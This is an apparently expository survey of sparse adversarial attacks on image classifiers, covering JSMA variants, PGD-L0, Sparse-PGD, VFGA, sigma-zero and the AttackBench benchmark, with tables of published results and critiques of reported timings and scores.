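The original JSMA needs a target class and a direction, either brightening or darkening. Trying every option on a ten-class problem takes 18 runs. Wiyatno and Xu removed both choices. Their non-targeted JSMA selects the pair of pixels that lowers the correct class's output and raises the others, and it stops at any wrong label. Maximal JSMA scores every pair for every class in both directions at each step, then makes the change with the highest score. It keeps a record of earlier changes to avoid undoing them.

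Each step of Maximal JSMA needs the derivatives of all ten classes, while a step of the targeted attack can be done with two backward passes. However, one run of Maximal JSMA replaces 18 runs of the targeted attack. The table gives the average number of values changed when the attacks had no limit on that number. For the targeted attacks, Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest target class for each image.

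| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, probabilities, brightening | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Targeted, logits, brightening | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| Non-targeted, probabilities, brightening | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Non-targeted, logits, brightening | 20.0 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Maximal, probabilities | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Maximal, logits | 15.3 | 22.0 | 25.7 |

Maximal JSMA beat the best targeted result on only one of the three datasets, MNIST, although it had more options at every step. Because the search is greedy, the best single step can lead towards a class that takes many more steps to reach. The non-targeted approach helped the logit version most, probably because it concentrates on lowering the correct class, which always has the highest score.

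Wiyatno and Xu also attacked networks that they had defensively distilled at T = 100. The versions that use probabilities fooled the MNIST network on 0.1% of images. The logit versions succeeded on at least 98.7%, and Maximal JSMA changed 14.7 values on average. Carlini and Wagner had found that the logit version failed on distilled networks. The results may differ because Wiyatno and Xu's attacks allowed an unlimited number of changes and chose the easiest class.

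### Weighted and Taylor JSMA

When JSMA uses logits, it weights all non-target classes equally. Combey and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns four classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, with class 2 as the target. Class 2 only has to overtake class 1, but JSMA gives the derivatives of classes 3 and 4 as much weight as those of class 1, even though classes 3 and 4 have little or no probability left to lose.

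Weighted JSMA multiplies each class's derivative by that class's probability F_j. With t as the target, the new attacks keep JSMA's score, aᵢ · |bᵢ|, and its conditions on the signs of a and b, but change what goes into it:

- Weighted JSMA: aᵢ = ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ, as in JSMA, and bᵢ = Σ F_j · ∂Z_j/∂xᵢ, summed over all classes j ≠ t.
- Taylor JSMA: the weighted aᵢ and bᵢ, each multiplied by (1 − xᵢ).

The derivatives below are invented to show the effect on the four-class example. The last column gives how fast the logarithm of the target's probability rises as each pixel increases.

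| Pixel | Class 1 | Class 2 (target) | Class 3 | Class 4 | JSMA score | Weighted score | Log-probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | +2.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −5 | 3 | 0 | −0.49 |

JSMA rejects pixel 1 because it raises class 4, even though class 4 is too far behind to matter, and picks pixel 2, which makes the target less likely. Weighted JSMA chooses correctly. Combey and colleagues explain why using the derivative of the target's log-probability, (1 − F_t) · aᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ is the weighted sum. If aᵢ is positive and bᵢ is negative, both terms are positive, so a small increase in the pixel raises the target's probability.

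The factor (1 − xᵢ) in Taylor JSMA is how much a pixel can still increase. A pixel at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, however large its derivatives are. Because the factor appears in both a and b, a single pixel's score is proportional to (1 − xᵢ)² for given derivatives.

Combey and colleagues tested the attacks on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. They targeted all nine wrong classes and allowed at most 112 values to change. The last column gives the time to attack 1,000 MNIST images one at a time, with nine targets each.

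| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST values changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed | Time on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 | 3,964 s |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 | 3,092 s |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 | 2,797 s |

The averages cover only successful attacks, so those for the new versions include images where JSMA fails. These images are presumably harder, yet the new versions still change fewer values on average. They are also faster because they need fewer iterations. However, in batches of 1,000 images, the three attacks took about the same time, because a batch runs until its slowest image finishes.

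The comparison is incomplete, however, because Combey and colleagues define JSMA with logits and report no targeted results for JSMA-F, which already chooses the pixels with the largest derivatives of the target's probability. The weighted score does have one likely advantage over JSMA-F, because it uses the raw derivative of the target's logit and so shouldn't round to zero when a network is extremely confident.

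The non-targeted attacks on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, used the first 1,000 test images and could change at most 3.7% of each image's values.

| Attack | Success | Average values changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.4% | 20.7 | 3,604 s |
| Non-targeted Weighted JSMA | 95.3% | 17.6 | 760 s |
| Non-targeted Taylor JSMA | 96.9% | 15.9 | 660 s |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.4% | 19.0 | 7,470 s |
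| Maximal Weighted JSMA | 99.4% | 15.5 | 6,302 s |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 97.8% | 13.6 | 260,751 s |

Non-targeted Taylor JSMA was 5.5 times faster than non-targeted JSMA. If failed attacks ran to the limit, the success rates and pixel counts imply that Taylor JSMA took only about a third fewer iterations, which would make it 1.5 times faster. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the code, since Combey and colleagues wrote their own version of non-targeted JSMA because Wiyatno and Xu's was not available.

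### Is the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack 50 times slower?

Combey and colleagues say that their attacks, Weighted and Taylor JSMA, are more than 50 times faster than the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack on CIFAR-10. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 images with nine targets each. It succeeded 99.89% of the time and changed 25 values on average, compared with about 38 for the new attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack took more than an hour and a half per image to produce all nine adversarial examples, while the new attacks took 100 seconds, a ratio of at least 54.

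They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with its published code, and their own with a version of CleverHans adapted for the new saliency maps. Both attacks processed one adversarial example at a time. They name an Intel Xeon 6126 processor and an Nvidia Tesla P100 graphics card for the MNIST timings, but say only that the Carlini-Wagner run used a GPU.

Combey and colleagues also say in their introduction that Carlini and Wagner report their L0 attack to be 20 times slower than JSMA. Carlini and Wagner give a figure of 2 to 10 times slower than their own optimised JSMA, and describe their attack as significantly faster than the unoptimised version. Combey and colleagues used the CleverHans JSMA. If that code was still as slow as in 2016, the Carlini-Wagner attack should have been faster than JSMA. CleverHans may have improved since then, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

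*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) reports a method that was 18 times faster than JSMA and 100 times faster than the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST. The Carlini-Wagner attack therefore took roughly 5.6 times as long as JSMA, which is within the range of 2 to 10.

Pass counts suggest that the ratio of Carlini-Wagner's running time to JSMA's could be much larger with default settings. Taylor JSMA needs 19 iterations to change 38 values, or about 210 passes in an implementation that runs one backward pass per class. The last round of Carlini's L0 code, in which the attack fails at every value of c, can take 42,000 passes. JSMA's search over pairs also takes time, which narrows the gap somewhat. The failed last round may therefore account for most of the Carlini-Wagner running time.

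Weighted and Taylor JSMA are faster than the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, but the factor of 54 compares two programs that each processed one example at a time. The Carlini-Wagner run also took about ten minutes per example, whereas Carlini and Wagner report that none of their attacks took more than a few minutes. Batching made Combey and colleagues' attacks four times faster and might speed up the L0 code too. Combey and colleagues acknowledge that none of the saliency-map attacks solves JSMA's problem with large images.

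### Keeping the k largest changes

PGD can work under L0 if it has a way to project onto the budget. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, give an exact projection for a budget of k whole pixels. PGD-L0 repeats these steps:

1. Divide the gradient of the cross-entropy by its L1 norm, multiply it by the step size and add it to the image.
2. Clip every colour value to its valid range.
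3. For each pixel, compute the squared distance from the original to the unclipped proposal, minus the squared distance from the clipped value to the proposal.
4. Keep the k pixels with the largest results and restore the others.

The third step accounts for changes that clipping would undo. Suppose that k = 1 and the attack proposes to move one grey pixel from 0.9 to 1.6 and another from 0.5 to 0.9. The first change is larger, but clipping limits that pixel to 1, which gives 0.7² − 0.6² = 0.13. The second gives 0.4² = 0.16, so the attack keeps the second change.

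PGD-L0 needs long steps, because with short ones a pixel outside the current set of changed pixels would rarely replace one inside it. *Sparse-RS* (2020), which introduced a random search for sparse changes, ran PGD-L0 on CIFAR-10 with a step size of half the number of input values. Since the gradient is scaled so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, this moves each input value by 0.5 on average before the projection.

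Croce and Hein ran PGD-L0 for 20 steps with ten restarts, or 400 passes for each pixel limit k. On MNIST it was the strongest attack they tested for k of 4 or more. On Restricted ImageNet, with 100 pixels allowed, it succeeded on 39.3% of images. SparseFool, a fast gradient attack, reached 49.4%, and CornerSearch, which uses only the network's outputs, reached 64.0%. CornerSearch sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours, ranks these changes by their effect on the logits, and samples combinations of the top-ranked changes.

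The same study also compared minimum-norm attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with the CleverHans versions of JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST pixels, mean / median | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 pixels, mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.6% | 83.9 / 46 | 100% | 54.5 / 47 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 87.9% | 46.0 / 44 | 100% | 16.6 / 11 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 19.4 / 12 | 100% | 16.1 / 12 |
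| CornerSearch | 97.4% | 9.2 / 7 | 99.6% | 2.8 / 2 |

CornerSearch, which uses no gradients, needed to change a median of two pixels on CIFAR-10, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed eleven. The gradient attacks had therefore found solutions far from the smallest possible. However, CornerSearch needs many forward passes. According to *Sparse-RS*, its ranking step alone takes 401,408 on an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels.

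Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, argue that PGD-L0 tends to get trapped in local maxima because the L0 budget is not convex. Their attack writes the perturbation as δ = p · m, where p holds a proposed change for every colour value and m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel that may change and a 0 for the rest. The attack can't take gradient steps on a mask of zeros and ones, so it gives each pixel a continuous score and builds the mask from the k highest scores. Each iteration works as follows:

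1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
2. Move p by a sign step, as in L∞ PGD, and clip it so that the image stays valid.
3. Move the scores along their own gradient, treating the choice of the top k as if it were smooth.
4. Rebuild the mask from the new scores.
5. If the mask has not changed for three iterations and the label is still correct, draw new random scores.

With the exact gradient, only the pixels in the mask get new colours in step 2, so the attack has little information about the others. Zhong and Liu's second version uses an "unprojected" gradient, which also gives new colours to pixels outside the mask. This version explores more, while the exact version is better at refining the current set of pixels. They combine both with Sparse-RS in a test suite, Sparse-AutoAttack, which runs each attack for up to 10,000 iterations. Momentum, automatic step sizes and the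 scale-free DLR loss, which help APGD, did not help under L0.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 changed pixels. The Sparse-PGD column gives the better of the two versions.

| Network | No attack | PGD-L0 | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained against L∞, with generated images | 92.4% | 26.9% | 9.9% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
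| Trained against L1, with APGD | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Trained with PGD-L0 | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Trained with Sparse-PGD | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Sparse-PGD was much stronger than PGD-L0 on every defended network except the one trained with Sparse-PGD. The two networks trained on sparse attacks look far more robust to gradient attacks than to Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients. The gap for the better Sparse-PGD version is 22 points on the first network and 20 on the second. A gradient-free attack beating gradient attacks is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of masked gradients. The network trained with Sparse-PGD is still the most robust in the table, but testing it with Sparse-PGD alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by a third.

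Zhong and Liu generate their training examples with 20 iterations, which makes training slow. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that replacing the 20 iterations with one-step Sparse-PGD produces networks that do poorly against Sparse-AutoAttack.

### VFGA: random step sizes and an early stop

JSMA usually pushes each chosen pixel to its limit. Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, instead try several random sizes for each change. Their Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA) changes one colour value per iteration:

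1. Find the value whose increase should lower the correct class's probability most, using its derivative times the room above it, 1 − xᵢ. Find the best value to decrease in the same way, using the room below it, xᵢ.
2. Draw ten random increases and ten random decreases, with a typical size equal to the room available, and clip them to the valid range.
3. Run the network on all 20 images and keep the one with the lowest probability for the correct class.
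4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise remove that value from the search and repeat.

The ranking in the first step resembles Taylor JSMA's. A folded Gaussian, a normal distribution with its negative half flipped to positive, has a mean proportional to its standard deviation, so the expected effect of a random change is roughly proportional to the derivative times the room. VFGA scores single values, so it avoids the pair search and runs on ImageNet. Césaire and colleagues show one ImageNet image on which a one-pixel version of JSMA had not changed the original class's probability after more than 3,000 iterations, while VFGA succeeded in under 400.

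| Attack | CIFAR-10, mean / median values | CIFAR-10 passes | ImageNet, mean / median values | ImageNet passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFGA | 17.0 / 11 | 99 | 198 / 64 | 1,133 |
| SparseFool | 36.5 / 9 | 520 | 348 / 168 | 2,531 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 8.3 / 8 | 1,927 | 44 / 37 | 5,602 |

These results are for untargeted attacks on undefended ResNet-18 and Inception v3 networks. The pass counts for VFGA must treat each sampled image as much less than one pass, because changing 17 values takes at least 17 iterations, and evaluating 20 images in each would take 340 forward passes. VFGA therefore reduces computation relative to Brendel-Bethge by less than the factor of almost 20 in the table, though a GPU can process the samples together. For random targets on CIFAR-10, VFGA needed to change an average of 641 values, compared with 89 for Sparse-RS. With 100 samples instead of ten, VFGA needed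 154.

### L1 as a stand-in for the count

The usual way to make the L0 count easier to optimise is to replace it with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, as SparseFool does. An L1 budget is convex and tends to produce sparse perturbations, but it doesn't force them to be sparse, as Zhong and Liu point out. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much three L1 attacks depend on sparsity by capping the change to any single colour value and tightening the cap in stages. In 18 tests on ordinary networks, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of each attack's original success, while the largest change fell by 80% and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. An L1 attack's success is therefore a poor guide to how many pixels an attacker has to change. The cap has to apply during the search, because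 clipping a finished FMN perturbation left 3.8% success, against 91.9% for an attack that worked within the cap throughout. Results were mixed on networks trained to resist attacks, and on two of them APGD lost too much success under any cap. The uncapped attacks also ran for only 100 steps from one start. On one vision transformer, a cap raised APGD's success from 63.5% to 78.8%, so the uncapped search must have missed solutions available to it.

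### Sigma-zero: a smooth count and a moving threshold

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a function that stays much closer to it than L1 does:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The slope is greatest at a change of about 0.018, where it is roughly 1,300 times the slope at 0.5. Gradient descent therefore pushes small changes towards zero and barely changes large ones, whereas with L1 it pushes all of them equally.

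Sigma-zero minimises this count, divided by the number of input values, plus the logit gap between the correct class and its strongest rival. The gap term is zero once the network is fooled, so from then on only the count has a gradient. This removes the need for the Carlini-Wagner constant c. The attack starts from the original image with a step size η of 1 and a threshold τ of 0.3, and repeats five steps:

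1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Move δ by η times the result, against the gradient, and clip the pixels to their valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than τ to zero.
4. Lower η along a cosine curve. Raise τ by 0.01 · η if the image fools the network, and lower it by the same amount if it doesn't.
5. Save δ if it fools the network with fewer changed values than any earlier solution.

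Step 3 makes the perturbation sparse. Cinà and colleagues found that without it, the attack changed every input value slightly. At the start, the step keeps only the changes to values whose gradient is at least 30% of the largest gradient.

The four-pixel network from the JSMA example shows how the threshold changes. All its pixels start at 0, and the gap between classes A and C is 3.5 + x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃ − 3x₄. Changing one pixel cannot close this gap, so the smallest successful attack changes two.

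| Step | τ | Perturbation | Gap | Fooled? | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | (0, 0.33, 0.67, 1) | −1.17 | yes | 3 |
| 2 | 0.31 | (0, 0, 0.54, 0.96) | −0.47 | yes | 2 |
| 3 | 0.32 | (0, 0, 0, 0.78) | 1.15 | no | 1 |
| 4 | 0.31 | (0, 0.33, 0.67, 1) | −1.17 | yes | 3 |

The attack finds the two-pixel solution in step 2, fails in step 3 because it removes one pixel too many, and then recovers. Each cycle of two successes and one failure raises the threshold τ by 0.01. By step 13, τ has passed 0.33, and the attack discards the change to the second pixel as soon as it computes it.

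Cinà and colleagues compared sigma-zero with 11 other attacks on 18 networks. The next table gives the median number of colour values changed and the average time per image for the minimum-norm attacks on four of the networks. Sigma-zero, FMN and Brendel-Bethge each used about 2,000 passes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, trained with extra data | CIFAR-10, trained against L1 | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, trained against L∞ |
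|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-zero | 11 (0.7 s) | 32 (0.4 s) | 5 (1.2 s) | 23 (5.7 s) |
| Brendel-Bethge | 16 (4.7 s) | 34 (5.3 s) | 7 (232 s) | 31 (178 s) |
| VFGA | 24 (0.6 s) | 51 (0.3 s) | 14 (1.2 s) | 66 (34 s) |
| FMN | 26 (0.6 s) | 52 (0.2 s) | 12 (0.7 s) | 58 (4.3 s) |

FMN is slightly faster per image than sigma-zero but changes about twice as many values. Brendel-Bethge changes nearly as few values as sigma-zero, especially on the network trained against L1, but takes up to about 200 times as long on ImageNet with the same number of passes. The small optimisation problem it solves at each step takes a long time under L0, so comparing pass counts alone would be misleading. VFGA used 11.7 GB of memory on the first CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1.5 GB for sigma-zero, and exceeded 40 GB on ImageNet until the researchers reduced the batch size.

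Cinà and colleagues also compared sigma-zero with fixed-budget attacks, stopping it as soon as it found an adversarial example within the budget. Sigma-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 configurations. With a budget of 24 colour values on the first CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 77.1% of images, compared with 72.5% for Sparse-RS and 66.4% for the better version of Sparse-PGD. With 100 values on the ordinary ImageNet network, sigma-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images and Sparse-PGD on 95.4%.

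These budgets count colour values, while Zhong and Liu designed Sparse-PGD to choose whole pixels. Their 20 pixels allow up to 60 colour values, so the figures in the two papers are not directly comparable. Sparse-PGD also ran for 1,000 iterations here, not the 10,000 used in Sparse-AutoAttack. Cinà and colleagues did not test JSMA or the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, and sigma-zero as published is untargeted. The evidence that sigma-zero outperforms the Carlini-Wagner attack is therefore indirect. For example, SparseFool roughly matched the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 in a 2019 comparison, but did far worse than sigma-zero in the 2024 tests.

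## Benchmarks that give every attack the same budget

Researchers who propose an attack usually also run the comparison in which it performs best. They choose the networks, the number of steps and the version of each competing attack's code, so the speed-ups claimed for DDN, FMN, ALMA and sigma-zero are not directly comparable. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, tests 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under the same rules, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues extended this approach from single attacks to combinations that share a budget.

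### How AttackBench runs an attack

The benchmark uses five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. One network for each dataset has no defence. Most of the others used some form of adversarial training, but the CIFAR-10 set also includes a network with a provable defence and one whose defence hides its gradients. Each attack runs on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images or on 5,000 ImageNet images. The attack code comes from six public libraries and, when available, from the attack's inventors. All attacks are untargeted and use their default settings.

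AttackBench wraps the network and leaves the attack's code unchanged. The wrapper counts every pass and stores the smallest adversarial perturbation the attack produces. This helps implementations that return the last image they tried even when an earlier adversarial image was closer to the original. Once an image has used its 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct label on every forward pass and a zero gradient on every backward pass, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't improve its result.

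To find the smallest ε at which a fixed-budget attack such as PGD succeeds, Cinà and colleagues run it ten times, with about 100 gradient steps per run to stay within the total computing budget. The search starts at 1/255 for L∞, 1 for L2 and 100 changed values for L0. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one of each, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest ε that failed and the smallest that succeeded. For an image that PGD can fool only at 5/255 or more, the ten values (in units of 1/255) are 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 4.5, 4.75, 4.875 and 4.94.

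Most implementations of the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack use far more than 2,000 passes by default, so Cinà and colleagues reduced both the number of steps and the search for the constant c to stay within that limit.

### The optimality score

For each attack, AttackBench draws a robustness curve, which shows the network's robust accuracy at every perturbation size ε. A stronger attack pushes the curve down sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. The benchmark also builds a "best attack" by taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any implementation found. The optimality score of an attack a on one network is

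score(a) = (ρ · ε₀ − area(a)) / (ρ · ε₀ − area(best)).

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the best attack has fooled the network on every image. Both areas are measured from ε = 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds leaves the curve flat at ρ, so its area is ρ · ε₀ and its score is 0. An attack that equals the best one on every image scores 1. The published formula has the accuracy at ε₀ in place of ρ, but that accuracy is zero by definition, and it is clear from the text that ρ is meant. An attack's overall score is its average over the networks.

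Suppose a network misclassifies one of five images from the start, and two attacks find these perturbation sizes on the five:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (already wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | fails | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The accuracy ρ and ε₀ are both 0.8, so ρ · ε₀ is 0.64. The area under a curve is the average perturbation size, with failures and anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The areas are 0.40 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.36 for the best attack. A therefore scores (0.64 − 0.40)/(0.64 − 0.36), or 0.86, and B scores (0.64 − 0.38)/(0.64 − 0.36), or 0.93.

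A's failure on image 5 did not lower its score, because the hardest image sets ε₀ and no attack can gain area on that image. One unusually hard image can also bring all the scores closer together. If image 5 had needed a change of 8 instead of 0.8, A would score 0.991 and B 0.996, although A's changes on images 2 to 4 would still be 20% larger than the best on average. Two attacks whose scores differ by one point can therefore differ substantially in perturbation size.

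The scores also depend on which attacks are included. If a third attack found a change of 0.1 on image 2, the best area would drop to 0.34, and the scores of A and B would fall to 0.80 and 0.87 even though neither attack had changed. The L2 benchmark compares 42 implementations on CIFAR-10 but only nine on ImageNet, because Cinà and colleagues left out some that had done badly on CIFAR-10. The best attack on ImageNet therefore comes from a smaller pool, so the higher scores there do not prove that the attacks come closer to the true minimum.

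### The leaders under each norm

The table gives the five highest CIFAR-10 scores for L2 and for L∞, the four highest for L0, and two low scores for L∞, all as percentages. Where several libraries produced similar results, the leading rows show the best version.

| Norm | Attack | Score | Passes per image | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Sigma-zero | 98.4 | 1,998 | 292 |
| L0 | FMN | 85.3 | 2,000 | 279 |
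| L0 | VFGA | 80.2 | 406 | 106 |
| L0 | PGD-L0 | 66.7 | 1,820 | 545 |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9 | 1,996 | 278 |
| L2 | APGD | 92.9 | 1,530 | 709 |
| L2 | Targeted APGD | 92.2 | 1,004 | 642 |
| L2 | PDGD | 91.7 | 1,988 | 280 |
| L2 | FMN | 90.8 | 1,996 | 275 |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD | 97.6 | 1,213 | 626 |
| L∞ | APGD | 97.5 | 1,530 | 712 |
| L∞ | BIM | 94.6 | 1,988 | 692 |
| L∞ | PGD | 93.2 | 1,990 | 282 |
| L∞ | PDPGD | 90.8 | 1,984 | 285 |
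| L∞ | FGSM | 62.9 | 60 | 7.9 |
| L∞ | CW (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | 62.5 | 1,961 | 2,314 |

The scores and pass counts are averages over the five networks, but each entry in the time column matches the slowest of the five in the appendix. Cinà and colleagues call this time the total runtime, but it cannot cover all 10,000 images, because DDN would then have computed 36,000 gradients a second on a large network with a single graphics card. It probably covers one batch of 128 images, which would be about two seconds per image for DDN.

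Sigma-zero's lead under L0 is the largest in the table. On ImageNet it scored 99.8, against 87.5 for FMN. VFGA used about a fifth of the passes, but on ImageNet it found adversarial examples for only 63.6% of the images and scored 71.2. The L0 comparison includes only six implementations. The benchmark lists JSMA among the attacks it covers but gives no score for JSMA or the CW L0 attack, so it does not compare either with sigma-zero.

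Under L2, the top five attacks are within about two points of one another, and their order depends on the network. ALMA scored 98.9 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 98.4 on an adversarially trained one, the best or joint best result on both. Its average fell to 76 because it scored only 37.6 on the network that hides its gradients, where FAB and DeepFool scored about 1. DDN leads mainly because it has no very low scores; its worst was 83.2. It also led on ImageNet, with 98.6.

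BIM, the oldest of the iterative gradient-sign attacks, did well under L∞. It was three points behind the leader on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it scored 98.0 to the leading targeted APGD's 99.2. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had also found the iterative gradient-sign method close to their own L∞ attack. Later methods have improved on BIM, but by less under L∞ than under L0.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the benchmark, lists sigma-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently do best. That overrates PDPGD, which scored 39.3 under L0 on CIFAR-10. Members of the benchmark team designed the winning attacks under L0 and L2, and one of them co-wrote AdvLib, the library behind many of the best results. But the team published the code, and other researchers designed the winning attack under L∞.

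### The Carlini-Wagner attacks with 2,000 passes

No version of the CW L2 attack reached the top five on CIFAR-10. The AdvLib version had an average score of 81.8 across the five networks, followed by Foolbox at 78.6, CleverHans at 78.3, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox at 69.4, and adversarial-attacks-pytorch at 64.8, which is the library that fixes c at 1 by default.

The three best versions scored between 95.5 and 96.0 on the undefended network, slightly below DDN's 98.0, but only 44 to 58 on the network with a provable defence. Under this budget, the attack is therefore weak mainly on unusual networks, as it was in the earlier MNIST tests by Pintor and colleagues.

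These scores measure CW with far fewer passes than it was designed to use. Carlini's L2 code allows up to 90 times as many as AttackBench's limit of 2,000, and in tests by Rony and colleagues, CW came close to ALMA on CIFAR-10 once it had about 16,000. It is fair to conclude that CW is a poor choice with a budget of 2,000 passes, but AttackBench has no results for a budget of 20,000.

Under L∞, the toolbox version of CW scored 62.5 and took 2,314 seconds, while FGSM scored 62.9 in 7.9 seconds. Most of CW's time comes from the toolbox's code, since the AdvLib implementation in the appendix by Cinà and colleagues averaged 63.0 and took at most 264 seconds. The AdvLib version's scores varied widely between networks. On one adversarially trained network it scored 94.9, the same as PDPGD. On another it found an adversarial example for every image but scored 0.6, because nearly all its changes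 were too large to count toward the score.

### How much the code matters

PGD and BIM follow almost the same procedure and used almost the same number of passes under L∞, but AdvLib's PGD took 282 seconds and Foolbox's BIM took 692. On the undefended network alone, the times were 261 and 692. When Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks on one image at a time, PGD took 10.0 seconds and BIM took 10.2. The likely cause of the gap on batches is the search over ε. After the first run, different images in a batch need different values, and AdvLib is the only library whose fixed-budget attacks accept a separate ε for each image. With the other libraries, the benchmark presumably has to split the batch.

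This also changes the comparison between DDN and APGD, which have the same L2 score but took 278 and 709 seconds. The 709 seconds were measured with the inventors' code on the slowest network, where APGD used 1,850 passes, more than its average of 1,530. AdvLib's version of APGD took 277 seconds on that network and scored 95.7, against 96.0 for the inventors' version. DDN's speed advantage therefore comes almost entirely from differences in code.

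Implementation affects the scores as well as the times:

- **APGD on ImageNet.** The inventors' code scored 36.2 under L2 and 39.1 under L∞, while AdvLib's scored 95.9 and 97.0. Cinà and colleagues note that the first uses cross-entropy by default and the second uses the scale-free DLR loss. They report no test with the losses swapped. On CIFAR-10 the inventors' version was slightly better under both norms, so the loss may not be the whole explanation.
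- **APGD under L1.** The score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9 with the inventors' code to about 26 with the toolbox's. The toolbox starts each run from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes at large values of ε before it could try small ones.
- **CW under L2.** The extra backward passes from computing two logit gradients separately show most clearly in the toolbox's version. On the undefended network it spent 1,524 passes on gradients and only 475 on evaluating images, and it scored 84.8. AdvLib's version split its passes evenly and scored 96.0.
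- **DDN.** AdvLib has two versions, and one of them, labelled DDN-NQ, apparently skips the step that rounds pixels to values an image file can store. It accounts for DDN's 92.9. The other version averaged 88.5, and on one network the two scored 98.0 and 82.4.

Some scores reflect software failures rather than the algorithm. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which must start from an image that the network already misclassifies, ranks last under L∞ on CIFAR-10 with a score of 32. On the network with a provable defence, it used 743 forward passes and no backward passes, so it never got past searching for a starting image. On the one network where it took several hundred gradient steps, it scored 90.7.

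A few of the low scores in the appendix cannot be right. The adversarial-attacks-pytorch version of APGD stopped after a single forward pass on every CIFAR-10 network and fooled none of them on images they had classified correctly. By the formula, it should score 0, but the appendix gives it between 56 and 66 under L∞. The same version scored about as well as the others when it ran on one image at a time, so the fault is probably in how it handles batches. The highest-ranked attacks have success rates close to 100% and are unlikely to share the problem, so the top of the ranking is more reliable than the bottom.

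### An earlier ranking: JSMA and random starts

Before AttackBench, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) had already ranked attacks by the area between their curve and the best one, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They split well-known attacks into interchangeable components, such as the loss, saliency map, optimiser and random start. They recombined these into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, and tested them on seven datasets that included network traffic and malware as well as images.

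No attack was best everywhere, and attacks that ranked well on one kind of network often did not rank well on another. For the L2 norm on MNIST, the ten best attacks on ordinary networks had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on networks trained to resist attack. Rankings on CIFAR-10 had little in common with those on the other datasets.

JSMA ranked only about thirtieth among 192 attacks built for L0 on MNIST (the paper's text and table disagree slightly on the rank). The researchers ran each attack for 1,000 iterations and recorded the L0 budget it needed to bring accuracy below 1%. About a third of the attacks reached that threshold. JSMA needed 17% of the available budget, while the best attack needed 10%. The JSMA tested was a simplified version that had no target class and changed one pixel at a time, so the result does not apply directly to the original, which searches for pairs of pixels.

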